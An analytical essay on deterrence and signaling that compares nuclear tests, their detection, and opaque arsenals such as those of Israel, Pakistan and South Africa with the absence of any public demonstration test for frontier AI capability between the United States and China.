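# AI capability has no public demonstration test: what this means for deterrence, signaling and misperception between states

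## What does it take to convince a rival of a capability?

Deterrence means keeping another state from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. The practice is old, but its modern theory dates from the years after 1945, when the United States and then the Soviet Union acquired nuclear weapons, against which neither had a reliable defense. A state that had built a bomb usually exploded one, as the Soviet Union did in 1949, and other states could detect the blast. States now also compete over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), above all the United States and China, but neither has a comparable event by which to judge the other's progress. How much this matters depends on how states form beliefs about each other's strength and what part public proof plays in those beliefs.

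### Deterrence works on beliefs

*How Much for the Pen*, a podcast from the US Army War College's War Room, makes the usual distinction between deterring an enemy, which means using threats to keep it from doing something, and compelling it, which means using threats to make it do something or stop what it has begun. A state can deter an attack by threatening punishment or by making the attack look likely to fail. Either way, the rival decides whether to attack, and it can act only on what it believes. The economist Schelling made this point in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, where he wrote that violence influences a victim through what the victim "believes can be withheld or inflicted". A weapon therefore can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, but a bluff that the rival believes may deter as well as a real weapon until someone challenges it.

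A rival has to judge both a state's capability (what it is able to do) and its resolve (what it is willing to do). Schelling points out in *The Art of Commitment* that fighting abroad takes military means, but persuading others that one would fight abroad, at great sacrifice and risk, also takes "projecting intentions". Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, draws a similar distinction in a talk that NSI's *What Deters and Why* (2018) summarizes. He sorts twelve variables behind successful deterrence into three groups: the would-be aggressor's motivation, the defender's clarity about what it wants to prevent and how it would respond, and whether the aggressor finds the threats credible and intimidating. Proof of a capability bears mainly on the third group, and even there it does not settle whether the state is willing to use that capability.

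A misperception is a false belief about a rival's capability or intentions that affects what a state does. A state can overestimate its rival or underestimate it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the fear that AI might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way everywhere indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believed in it might still be tempted to attack first.

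### Why rivals do not simply tell each other

States often fail to correct each other's mistaken beliefs by talking, even when those beliefs are dangerous to both sides. The standard explanation comes from the political scientist James Fearon. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts with the puzzle of why rational states fight at all, since war is costly and they should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer.

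In Fearon's example, two players divide $100. Either can instead go to war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, suppose two states are dividing something of value 1, state A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost the states *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. If neither state likes or dislikes risk itself, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. He called this interval the bargaining range. It exists because war destroys something the states could otherwise have shared.

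The two sides can fail to see the range when they disagree about their relative strength. If each player is sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. This can happen even when neither is certain. If A puts its own chance of winning at *p* and B puts its own at *r*, then on Fearon's assumptions no settlement looks acceptable to both once *p* + *r* exceeds 1 + *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. In the dollar example the threshold is 140 percent, so two players who each expect to win with a probability of 65 percent can still strike a deal, but two who each expect 75 percent cannot.

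Fearon attributed wide disagreement between rational governments to private information, which is what a state knows about its own strength or intentions and its rival does not. He found it entirely plausible that, in a complicated world, analysts with the same facts could also draw different conclusions. He set this explanation aside, since strictly rational observers with the same evidence should reach the same estimate. That exclusion suits his theory better than it suits a new technology, because analysts may well share the facts about the technology and still disagree about what they mean for a war.

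Private information alone does not explain a war, because states could share it. Fearon argues that they don't because they also want a good bargain. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or ward off challenges. It may hide its strength because disclosure would expose a weakness or spoil a first strike, and it may hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor. If a challenger would demand less from any state that declared itself ready to fight, every state would say it was ready, whether or not that was true. The challenger would learn nothing from such statements, which economists call cheap talk.

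In July 1914 Russia failed to convince Germany of its resolve. Its foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning changed little in Berlin, where Secretary of State Jagow had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon's example for capability is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own army. Britain, a recent ally, understood that improvement better than other European powers did. But Japan could not convince Russia. The Russians had no reason to believe announcements about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining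 how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. Fearon made this part of his argument with some caution, and conceded that nobody had yet worked out the theory of why states conceal capabilities.

The argument that better information will keep the peace has two limits. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, replied that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is much like explaining why a coin came up heads. Reducing uncertainty would then lower the risk of war without guaranteeing peace in any single crisis. Fearon himself identified the second limit, which he called a commitment problem. A state that expects to be much weaker in the future may attack now, even though both sides agree on the present odds, because the rising state cannot bind itself not to use its later strength. Accurate knowledge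 does not remove this problem and can contribute to it, since the declining state attacks for this reason only if it foresees the shift. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to AI and treats commitment as the more serious.

### Signals that cost something

A state's claim becomes informative when it is backed by a costly signal, an act that a state without the claimed strength or intention could not, or would not, imitate. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two kinds, tying hands and sinking costs. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) distinguishes four by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the amount depends on what the sender does later.

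| Signal | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, because only a sender that backs down pays | A president publicly promises to defend an ally, and voters would punish a retreat |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | A state builds a military base in the ally's country |
| Installment costs | Later, often year after year | No | The state staffs, guards and maintains the base |
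| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, because a sender that follows through recovers part of the outlay | A state builds bomb shelters, which reduce its losses if it does fight |

The four signals persuade in different ways. A government that has tied its hands has given itself a reason to keep its word. Money already spent on a base gives it no such reason, but suggests that it cared enough to spend. When a government pays in installments, the observer also has to judge whether the payments will continue, because some governments can stop them. Shelters reduce the harm a government would expect from a war, so its threat to fight is easier to believe, even if they do nothing to help it win.

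Real signals usually combine more than one kind of cost. When President Kennedy announced the naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he committed the United States to what he said could be months of effort, which is an installment cost. He also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, a reducible cost in Quek's terms. Fearon observed that the acts that best separate a resolved state from a bluffer, such as mobilizing troops, often do so because they create a real risk of war. In his 1997 model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by sinking costs or by tying their hands. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries the greater risk of war.

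The evidence that such signals work on real audiences is mixed. Quek ran experiments with 1,707 American adults, who read about an imaginary Country X that threatened war over a piece of territory. He varied the cost of the threat from 0 to 2 to 10, where 10 meant extremely costly, and asked how likely X was to carry it out. For tied hands, sunk costs and installments, a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0, but a cost of 2 did not. Only reducible costs also raised credibility at a cost of 2. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that tied hands and sunk costs both shaped their assessments of resolve. But Quek cites an earlier experiment of his own in which players gave way equally often whether or not they received a sunk-cost signal. He also cites Marc Trachtenberg's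 study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that leaders' fear of punishment by their own publics had been crucial in any of them.

Nearly all of this work concerns resolve. Analysts have begun to apply it to AI, again mostly to how states convey intentions. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, has sorted possible AI commitments under the same four headings. Demonstrating capability is a somewhat different problem, because the most convincing evidence is an act that a state without the capability cannot perform, however much it is willing to sacrifice. For military power, that act has often been war. Fearon noted that a rising state may seek out a fight to show that it is stronger than others realize. Schelling similarly observed that states often communicate the power to hurt "by some performance of it". A weapons test demonstrates that power without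 attacking an enemy, though it may still harm other people.

### The AI vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Its developer first trains a very large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and computer code. This takes many thousands of specialized chips. The developer then rewards good answers and completed tasks to train the model to follow instructions, work through problems and use tools such as a web browser.

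Developers have to test a model after training to find out what it can do. They and outside testers use evaluations, which are structured tests of an AI system's capabilities or tendencies. A tester may give the model mathematics problems, software to repair or a simulated computer network to break into, and then score the results. The score depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing time and additional training the tester uses to draw out the model's best performance.

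A company that has built a model decides separately whether to release it. It can keep the model for its own work, either temporarily or permanently, a practice known as internal deployment. It can sell access through an app or a programming interface while keeping the weights on its own servers, or it can publish the weights so that anyone with enough computing power can download, run and test the model. Private firms generally make this choice, and CSET notes that their motives may differ from those of their home governments.

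Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are levels of AI that developers hope or fear to reach. AGI would match people across most intellectual work, though there is no agreed definition. Superintelligence would far exceed people in nearly every intellectual field. Patell and Guest use "powerful AI" instead of choosing between the two terms. They mean AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks, and they note that several American developers openly aim to build it. Since 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so in an official text the phrase may refer only to present systems.

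### Three jobs for a public test

A public test can prove a capability only if outsiders can observe it and a state without the capability could not stage it. The rival then does not have to trust anyone's word, which reduces the difficulty Japan faced in 1904.

Deterrence requires more than proof that a capability exists. The rival must also believe that the capability could harm it or defeat its plans, and that the owner would use it. A test can make a threat credible when the owner already seems willing to act and only its ability is in doubt, but it helps much less when the doubt is about the owner's resolve.

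A demonstration can mark a state as a member of a group only if governments roughly agree on the threshold for membership and treat states that have crossed it differently from those that have not. Even when technical evidence establishes that a device worked, only other governments can confer that status. A state that showed its rival a weapon in private might therefore prove the capability and strengthen its threats without gaining any public status.

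This section examines the claim that nuclear explosions served all three purposes and that nothing does so for AI. The historical question is how much other governments learned from the explosions and what they had to find out by other means. The question about AI is whether evaluation scores, product releases or some event not yet devised could give Washington and Beijing comparable evidence about each other's AI.

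## What did a nuclear test tell other states?

A nuclear explosion is unusually good evidence about a weapons program. It happens at one place and one moment, and it sends out waves that instruments can record thousands of kilometers away. Scientists can estimate its yield, the energy it releases, in kilotons (one kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT). A government could imitate a small nuclear blast with a large amount of ordinary explosive, but it could not imitate the radioactive fragments left when uranium or plutonium atoms split.

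A test gives other states evidence mainly about the device that exploded. It does not show how many more devices the testing state has built, whether one would fit on a missile, or when its leaders would use one. The American device Ivy Mike exploded with the force of more than ten million tons of TNT in 1952, but it was the size of a small building and no aircraft could have carried it.

### The first Soviet test

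The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. US Air Force weather aircraft were carrying filter papers to catch radioactive dust, and in early September one of them collected some between Japan and Alaska. Chemists separated out the fragments of split atoms. Each kind decays at its own known rate, so the proportions that remained showed that the fragments had all formed at about the same time, near the end of August. A reactor produces such fragments gradually, so a Soviet reactor accident was an unlikely source.

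Some officials still doubted that the Soviets had a bomb. American intelligence had expected them to get one most likely in 1953, and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson continued to suspect a reactor accident. A panel of scientists under Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American weapons research during the war, judged that the evidence pointed to a bomb test. President Truman informed the public on 23 September, but he spoke of "an atomic explosion" rather than a bomb. In 1953, just after leaving office, he said he was not convinced that the Soviets had a working bomb. The Soviet news agency added to the confusion by attributing the reports to construction blasting while claiming that the country had had the secret of the bomb since 1947.

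The doubters were right that debris from an explosion does not prove that a state has a usable weapon, but their reluctance probably came more from their earlier expectations. Fearon's theory left out this kind of disagreement over shared facts.

### How outsiders detect a test today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) now runs a worldwide monitoring network of seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide sensors (Horschig, 2025, *Fragile Consensus?*).

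Seismometers matter most for underground tests. Analysts tell a blast from an earthquake by comparing two types of seismic waves. A blast pushes rock outward in every direction, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves. Analysts work out the place and time from when the waves reach several stations. They estimate the yield from the strength of the waves, but uncertainty about the rock and the depth makes the estimate less precise. Seismic waves can't show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical.

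Hydroacoustic sensors pick up explosions in or near the ocean, where sound travels very far. Infrasound sensors pick up sound waves in the air that are too low for people to hear. Both help locate a blast and show whether it was in water or in the atmosphere. Only radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, can confirm that a blast was nuclear. Those particles and gases may take days or weeks to reach a station on the wind, and a well-sealed underground test may release too little to detect.

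Satellites can also detect the light from an explosion in the atmosphere. In September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the Indian Ocean that looked like a test of about 3 kilotons (Rabinowitz 2010, *Deterrence and the Handicap Principle*). No state claimed it, and experts still dispute what it was.

### How tests became expensive

Early in the Cold War, testing did little harm to a government's standing abroad. Rabinowitz describes tests in that period as prestigious and legitimate, and the United States carried out 433 in the 1960s. Attitudes changed partly because of radioactive fallout. In 1954 the American Castle Bravo test contaminated Pacific islanders and a Japanese fishing crew, and Horschig traces much of the early protest to that test. A 1963 treaty banned its members from testing anywhere but underground. In 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the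 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, with 158 states in favor and only India, Libya and Bhutan against.

That treaty has never entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not. But all five established nuclear powers had declared a halt to testing by 1996, and after the vote any new test looked like defiance.

Rabinowitz argues that the norm against testing turned tests into costly signals. She borrows from the biologist Amotz Zahavi, who proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail attracts mates because it is a burden that only a strong bird can bear. Other biologists disputed the idea until Alan Grafen showed mathematically in 1990 that such signals could stay honest under plausible conditions. Rabinowitz reasons that a government that tests despite expecting sanctions shows how much it will endure for its deterrent, which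 makes its threats more credible. She adds that this works only if others detect the test, since a state that tested in secret would avoid punishment.

According to this argument, other governments could learn two things from a nuclear test after 1996. The explosion was evidence of the testing state's capability, whatever the world thought of testing. The state's willingness to incur sanctions was also evidence of its resolve, but it faced sanctions only because the world disapproved of testing.

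Pakistan's decision to test in 1998 fits her account well. India carried out three nuclear tests on 11 May and two more on 13 May. President Clinton then called Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, five times to talk him out of testing too. He offered foreign aid, an invitation to the White House and the delivery of F-16 jets that Pakistan had already partly paid for. Finance Minister Sartaj Aziz warned colleagues that sanctions would cripple the economy, which was in recession and short of foreign currency. Pakistan tested on 28 May anyway. The United States stopped development aid and military sales to both countries, barred American banks from lending to them and sought to delay their loans from international institutions.

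North Korea meant its first nuclear test, in October 2006, as a message to Washington. The Bush administration had been refusing bilateral talks. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within about a week of the test, but by the end of the month American and North Korean negotiators had met secretly in Beijing. In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down its Yongbyon reactor in return for energy aid and cash, in a deal that did not mention its existing weapons. After it tested again in May 2009, it faced wider sanctions and got no comparable deal.

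The sanctions of 1998 may have revealed little about resolve, because a less resolved government might also have accepted them. Rabinowitz reports that Pakistan expected commercial pressures to soften any sanctions quickly, and they did. Congress exempted agricultural credits within about two months, and Washington lifted the remaining sanctions in September 2001. She counts the recovery of India's and Pakistan's relations with the United States as a reward for testing, but Washington also wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and saw India as a counterweight to China and Russia. She also concedes that nobody can measure deterrence, and with only three countries to compare, it is hard to tell how much the tests themselves achieved.

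### Signals, engineering or votes?

Rabinowitz acknowledges that the three governments also tested to check their designs and to please domestic audiences, but she treats the foreign audience as most important and examines little else. The tests' timing and technical details allow a rough comparison of the three explanations.

The reasons for testing are hardest to separate in India's case. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had promised in its 1998 manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", and its government tested less than eight weeks after taking office. This suggests a domestic political motive, but Prime Minister Vajpayee told his scientists to prepare only after Pakistan had tested a missile that could apparently reach India's largest cities, and he wrote to President Clinton that India's security was getting worse. Engineering may have mattered too. Experts generally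 think that a competent state can rely on a simple first-generation bomb without testing it, but designers have much more reason to test a thermonuclear device, in which a fission explosion sets off a larger fusion reaction. India said that it had exploded one.

Pakistan had less need for technical proof. It had tested its designs in 1983 without a nuclear explosion, and Indian and Israeli intelligence believed that China had exploded a Pakistani device for it the following year. Pakistan did not hold its own nuclear tests until 17 days after India's first tests, which suggests that it was responding to India. Sharif was also responding to his own public. He told Clinton that he was under heavy pressure at home, and a poll afterwards found that 97 percent of Pakistanis approved of the tests.

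The engineering explanation is strongest for North Korea. Its first explosion was very weak, and its second reached an estimated 10 to 20 kilotons. By 2017 it had conducted six tests, and it said the last was of a hydrogen bomb. One would expect roughly this pattern from engineers correcting and improving a design, although Horschig thinks North Korea also wanted to display its progress.

A nuclear test demonstrates the same capability even if the government ran it to please voters. But the motive does affect what rivals can infer about resolve. If India accepted sanctions mainly because testing was popular, its acceptance was weaker evidence of how it would behave in a war with Pakistan.

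### When the test corrected the boast

A public test can also expose an exaggeration. India said its main devices in 1998 were a 12-kiloton fission bomb and a 43-kiloton thermonuclear one, and Pakistan claimed five simultaneous explosions on 28 May and another two days later. American analysts used seismic and other data to confirm that both countries had tested, but the data suggested lower yields than either had claimed. The doubts about India centered on the thermonuclear device, so other governments could accept that India had a working fission bomb without accepting that it had a working thermonuclear one.

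North Korea announced in February 2005 that it had assembled nuclear warheads. Rabinowitz puts the estimated yield of its 2006 test at between 0.05 and 0.2 kilotons, at most about one seventy-fifth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Conventional explosives could have produced a blast of that size, so seismic data alone could not establish that the explosion was nuclear. American intelligence confirmed that it was only after finding radioactivity in air samples. The result supported North Korea's claim to have a nuclear device, but cast doubt on whether it had a reliable weapon.

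Washington still opened talks within weeks. If the test caused that change, as Rabinowitz argues, it did so without demonstrating much explosive power. It may have been enough that North Korea had tested a nuclear device and showed no sign of stopping.

### Paying a state not to test

Because a public test forced other governments to react, the United States sometimes tried to buy a state's restraint. In the 1980s it needed Pakistan's help in the covert war against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. The Reagan administration put together a five-year, $3.2 billion aid package and suspended earlier nuclear sanctions. Rabinowitz writes that the Pakistanis took this to mean Washington would tolerate their bombs if they stayed "in the Pakistani basement". In December 1984 the head of Pakistan's enrichment program, A. Q. Khan, told President Zia that his laboratory was ready for a nuclear test. Zia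 was pleased but decided against a test because he did not want to lose American aid.

American presidents kept certifying to Congress until 1990 that Pakistan had no nuclear device, despite growing intelligence to the contrary. In exchange for the aid, Pakistan had withheld public proof, which let both governments avoid the consequences of what they knew. Rabinowitz's later book, *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, examines similar American understandings with Israel and South Africa.

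The arrangement with Pakistan also shows how much its willingness to test depended on what it stood to lose. After the Soviets left Afghanistan, Washington froze $564 million in aid and withheld the F-16s, and it later restored little of the aid. By 1998 Pakistan had far less American money to lose than in 1984, and Clinton's offers came from a government that had already withheld aid and aircraft. Pakistan's decision to test in 1998 need not mean that it had become more resolved since Zia's time.

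### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

Horschig counted six nuclear tests in this century, all by North Korea, and at least 11 threats to test. Russia usually said that it would test only if the United States did so first. She found that Russian nuclear threats were most severe when Russia's army was advancing slowly in Ukraine, and she interpreted them as a way to apply pressure rather than a sign that a test was coming. Such threats are closer to cheap talk than the tests of 1998 were.

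On 30 October 2025, just before meeting Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests American nuclear weapons. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests and others thought he meant explosive tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not clear this up. The energy secretary said there were no current plans for explosive tests.

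In Just Security's *Trump's Nuclear Testing Remark Was a Signal — Not a Strategy*, a former deputy head of the agency that maintains American warheads read Trump's post as a message to Moscow and Beijing, meant to convey "resolve rather than readiness". The essay found no technical reason to test. American laboratories can simulate how a warhead behaves, and they are developing a new one, the W93, without exploding it. An underground test in Nevada would probably take years to prepare, although Trump had promised that the process would "begin immediately". The experts Losey consulted for *Experts* (2025) expected that if the United States conducted a full test, other countries would test too and use the opportunity to catch up in nuclear knowledge. This could particularly help China, which conducted only 45 known tests between 1964 and 1996.

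In February 2026, DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the administration's phrase "an equal basis" referred to tests that Russia and China had conducted despite their declared moratoria (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He accused China of conducting a test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by decoupling. This means exploding the device inside a large underground chamber instead of packing it tightly against the rock, so that less of the shock reaches distant sensors.

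Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2012 US National Academies report for how much decoupling reduces an explosion's apparent yield. In a salt dome, decoupling has reduced it by a factor of as much as 70. In hard rock, such as the granite at China's Lop Nur test site, the report put the factor at 20 to 40, so a 400-ton explosion there would look like one of 10 to 20 tons.

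Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, later presented the public evidence. A seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometers from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75, and Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. The CTBTO replied that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the roughly 500 tons at which its network can detect tests, so it could not determine their cause from these data alone. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a wave pattern consistent with an explosion, but noted that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. According to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* (2026), an American think tank's study of satellite images was also inconclusive. China called the charge groundless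 and a pretext for American tests.

Even if Yeaw was right about an explosion, seismic readings could not show that it was nuclear. Horschig's claim a year earlier that the monitoring network made secret testing almost impossible holds for large explosions, but the 2020 dispute concerned a much smaller one. Seismologists can sometimes detect explosions of a few tons at a known test site by comparing new signals with old ones, but detecting an event does not identify it. A state could therefore learn a good deal from a small test while its rivals learned almost nothing. Liang reports that explosions under 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, and that those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help to improve designs.

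American plans remained vague. Yeaw said that an equal basis did not mean a return to huge atmospheric blasts like Ivy Mike, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026). In March DiNanno told senators that the government had not decided what any testing program would look like, and he did not rule out underground explosions, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests. NNSA (2026) quoted its administrator as calling the experiment a "clear message" that America would never be outmatched. If the work improves detection, testing in secret will become riskier for other states.

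In mid-November, Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026) reported that Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian diplomat, had urged nuclear states to keep their moratoria and promised proportionate countermeasures if the United States or anyone else tested. He thought it too optimistic to rule out a return to testing. Days later, Trump, Xi and Russian president Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* called the language of the agreement modest and non-committal. Yeaw had said in February that future talks on strategic stability might cover nuclear testing and some means of verifying it.

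## Could a state become a nuclear power without testing?

American officials knew a good deal about Pakistan's bomb program in the 1980s, even though Pakistan had not tested a weapon. South Africa built six nuclear weapons without an acknowledged test, and most experts believe that Israel has had an arsenal for about half a century, also without one. If such weapons deterred anyone, nuclear deterrence depended less on public tests than the comparison with AI implies.

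### The legal line

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states began signing in 1968, forbids members that are not nuclear-weapon states to acquire nuclear weapons. Article IX defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so.

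India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The label made no legal difference, because Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers any nuclear explosive device. India had never joined the treaty, and its test came more than seven years after the cutoff of 1 January 1967. Pakistan and North Korea also tested too late, and no state has been able to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty since that date.

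Governments can still treat a state as a nuclear power if it lacks that title. Hamidi (2025), in *The Puzzle of Nuclear Status*, distinguishes a state's nuclear capability (the technology it has) from its nuclear status (whether others recognize it as nuclear). India's first explosion did not settle its capability or its status. The explosion yielded perhaps 2 to 4 kilotons, and Indian scientists wanted another test before the armed forces received a weapon. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, think India began producing weapon components only in the 1980s or early 1990s. India tested again in 1998, but Hamidi argues that its status became less contested because of a nuclear trade agreement with the United States in 2008, 34 years after the first explosion.

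### Counting explosions or counting material

*When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?* (Hymans, 2010) compares two ways to date when a state becomes a nuclear power. Analysts traditionally used the state's first nuclear test. More recently, many have used the point at which it acquires a "significant quantity" of fissile material, meaning enough uranium or plutonium for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, sets this at 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

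In 1979, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and two colleagues argued for judging a state's nuclear status by the nuclear material it holds. They reasoned that if a government could assemble a bomb within days, nobody would get useful warning, so it could already coerce others much as a nuclear power could. Supporters of this approach also point to Israel, which analysts would not count as a nuclear power if they waited for a test.

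Hymans objected that outsiders can rarely tell how much material a state has. In November 1993 American intelligence agencies thought North Korea more likely than not had one or two nuclear weapons, because they believed it had extracted enough plutonium. By 2002 the CIA was telling Congress that North Korea had one weapon and possibly two. In 2008 North Korea handed over about 18,000 pages of technical records, which reportedly indicated that it had removed no plutonium from its reactor before 1992.

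He also thought that turning material into a weapon was much harder than the newer approach implied, for political and organizational as well as technical reasons. Japan has had thousands of significant quantities and has not built a bomb. Finally, he worried that a lower threshold might tempt more governments to try to reach it, and would spare their leaders the momentous decision to go further.

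Later evidence weakened one part of this argument. Hymans doubted American suspicions that North Korea had a large uranium enrichment program, but in November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant. Fissile material is as hard to count as he said, but outsiders can underestimate the amount as well as overestimate it.

As a compromise, Hymans proposed that analysts keep the first test as their marker but add an asterisk to any untested, military-run program that has a significant quantity of nuclear material. The asterisk would mean that they were less sure the state was still non-nuclear. He reasoned that armed forces tend to favor offensive strategies, and that an untested arsenal preserves the chance of surprise. Of the ten states he counted as having become nuclear powers, all four with civilian-run programs had tested first, but only three of the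 six with military-run programs had certainly done so.

Ten cases is a small sample, and Hymans later reclassified one of them. In 2010 he thought Pakistan probably had usable weapons before it tested, but Hymans and Gratias (2013) concluded in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* that it probably did not. They also described Israel's untested arsenal as more a political outcome than a strategic choice, which fits poorly with the idea that states skip testing to attack by surprise.

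### The untested bomb at Hiroshima

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 used a design that nobody had tested. The bomb tested in New Mexico three weeks earlier used plutonium and worked differently. The Hiroshima bomb was a gun-type weapon, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another to start the chain reaction. Engineers could test the gun separately with a dummy projectile.

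In *A step toward what?*, Mian describes how confident the American bomb's designers were. They had the weapon ready by early May 1945. In June, a group of project scientists proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island, and did not mention in their report that it might fail. Hymans argues that without the New Mexico test, American leaders would still have doubted that they had a working bomb. Japan knew nothing of that test and learned of the weapon from the attack. Even then, some Japanese commanders argued that the Americans could not have many more.

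A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2002 that new nuclear states could have reasonable confidence in gun-type and simple plutonium weapons without nuclear testing. Mian infers that a test may not be a useful sign that a state has become a nuclear power, which is a fair point about engineering, although a state's rivals cannot inspect that engineering.

### Israel's open secret

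Nuclear opacity means holding nuclear weapons without declaring or openly testing them, as Israel is believed to do. By 1968, American intelligence believed Israel could assemble weapons very quickly. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that the United States would tolerate an Israeli bomb as long as Israel did not acknowledge it. The United States continued to supply Israel with aid and advanced weapons.

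It is less clear what Israel's enemies believed. Hymans and Gratias write that Egypt largely took Israel's non-nuclear posture at face value between 1967 and 1973. Levite and Dalton presume that Egyptian officials had some estimate of Israel's capability and weighed the risk of nuclear use before they attacked in October 1973. Egypt's attack fits both accounts. If Egyptian leaders thought Israel had no bomb, fear of nuclear retaliation could not have deterred them. If they suspected it had one, they may have judged that Israel would not use it over an offensive in territory it had captured in 1967.

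Israel's later enemies had much less reason to doubt that it had nuclear weapons. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's nuclear plant. Iraq still fired about 40 missiles at Israel in 1991, but none carried chemical weapons. Israel's arsenal may explain that restraint, but so may American threats. In any case, Israel had persuaded most of the world that it had the bomb without ever saying so.

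### Pakistan's doubts about its own bomb

Hymans and Gratias base their revised view of Pakistan on later statements by Pakistanis. Former president Pervez Musharraf said the country had no operational nuclear weapons until about a year after its 1998 tests. The physicist Samar Mubarakmand recalled that Pakistan could have behaved like Israel if it had been sure of its design, and he was grateful to India for giving it an occasion to test. Levite and Dalton write instead that Pakistan was apparently making weapons by the early 1990s but storing the nuclear cores, warheads and delivery vehicles separately.

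Fearon's account of private information assumes that a state knows its own strength and that only its rival is unsure of it. Pakistan's leaders apparently did not know their own country's strength. According to Levite and Dalton, Saddam Hussein was in a similar position because Iraqi scientists had promised him faster progress than was technically feasible.

India had to act on its suspicions long before Pakistan tested a bomb in 1998. During a military crisis in January 1987, A. Q. Khan told an Indian journalist that Pakistan had the bomb. The two countries drew back from war then and again in 1990, and historians disagree about whether fear of a Pakistani bomb was a reason. They still fought after both had tested openly, when Pakistani troops seized positions in 1999 near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India drove them out without sending ground forces across the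 line, and nuclear weapons may have helped keep the war limited.

### South Africa and the flash of 1979

South Africa built six gun-type weapons between 1979 and 1989. Mian reports that its engineers relied on computer codes, scale models and trials of the gun, and dropped bombs filled with natural uranium, which could not explode. South Africa had earlier prepared a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, but the Soviet Union and the United States discovered it in 1977 and pressed South Africa not to use it.

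The government later adopted a three-stage strategy. It would first deny having weapons. If a war went badly, it would reveal them privately to Western governments, above all the United States, hoping they would intervene. It would announce the weapons or test one openly only if that failed. South Africa never officially moved past the first stage, and President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons in 1993, after engineers had dismantled them. Its enemies could have responded only to rumors and suspicions, so the arsenal probably did little to deter them.

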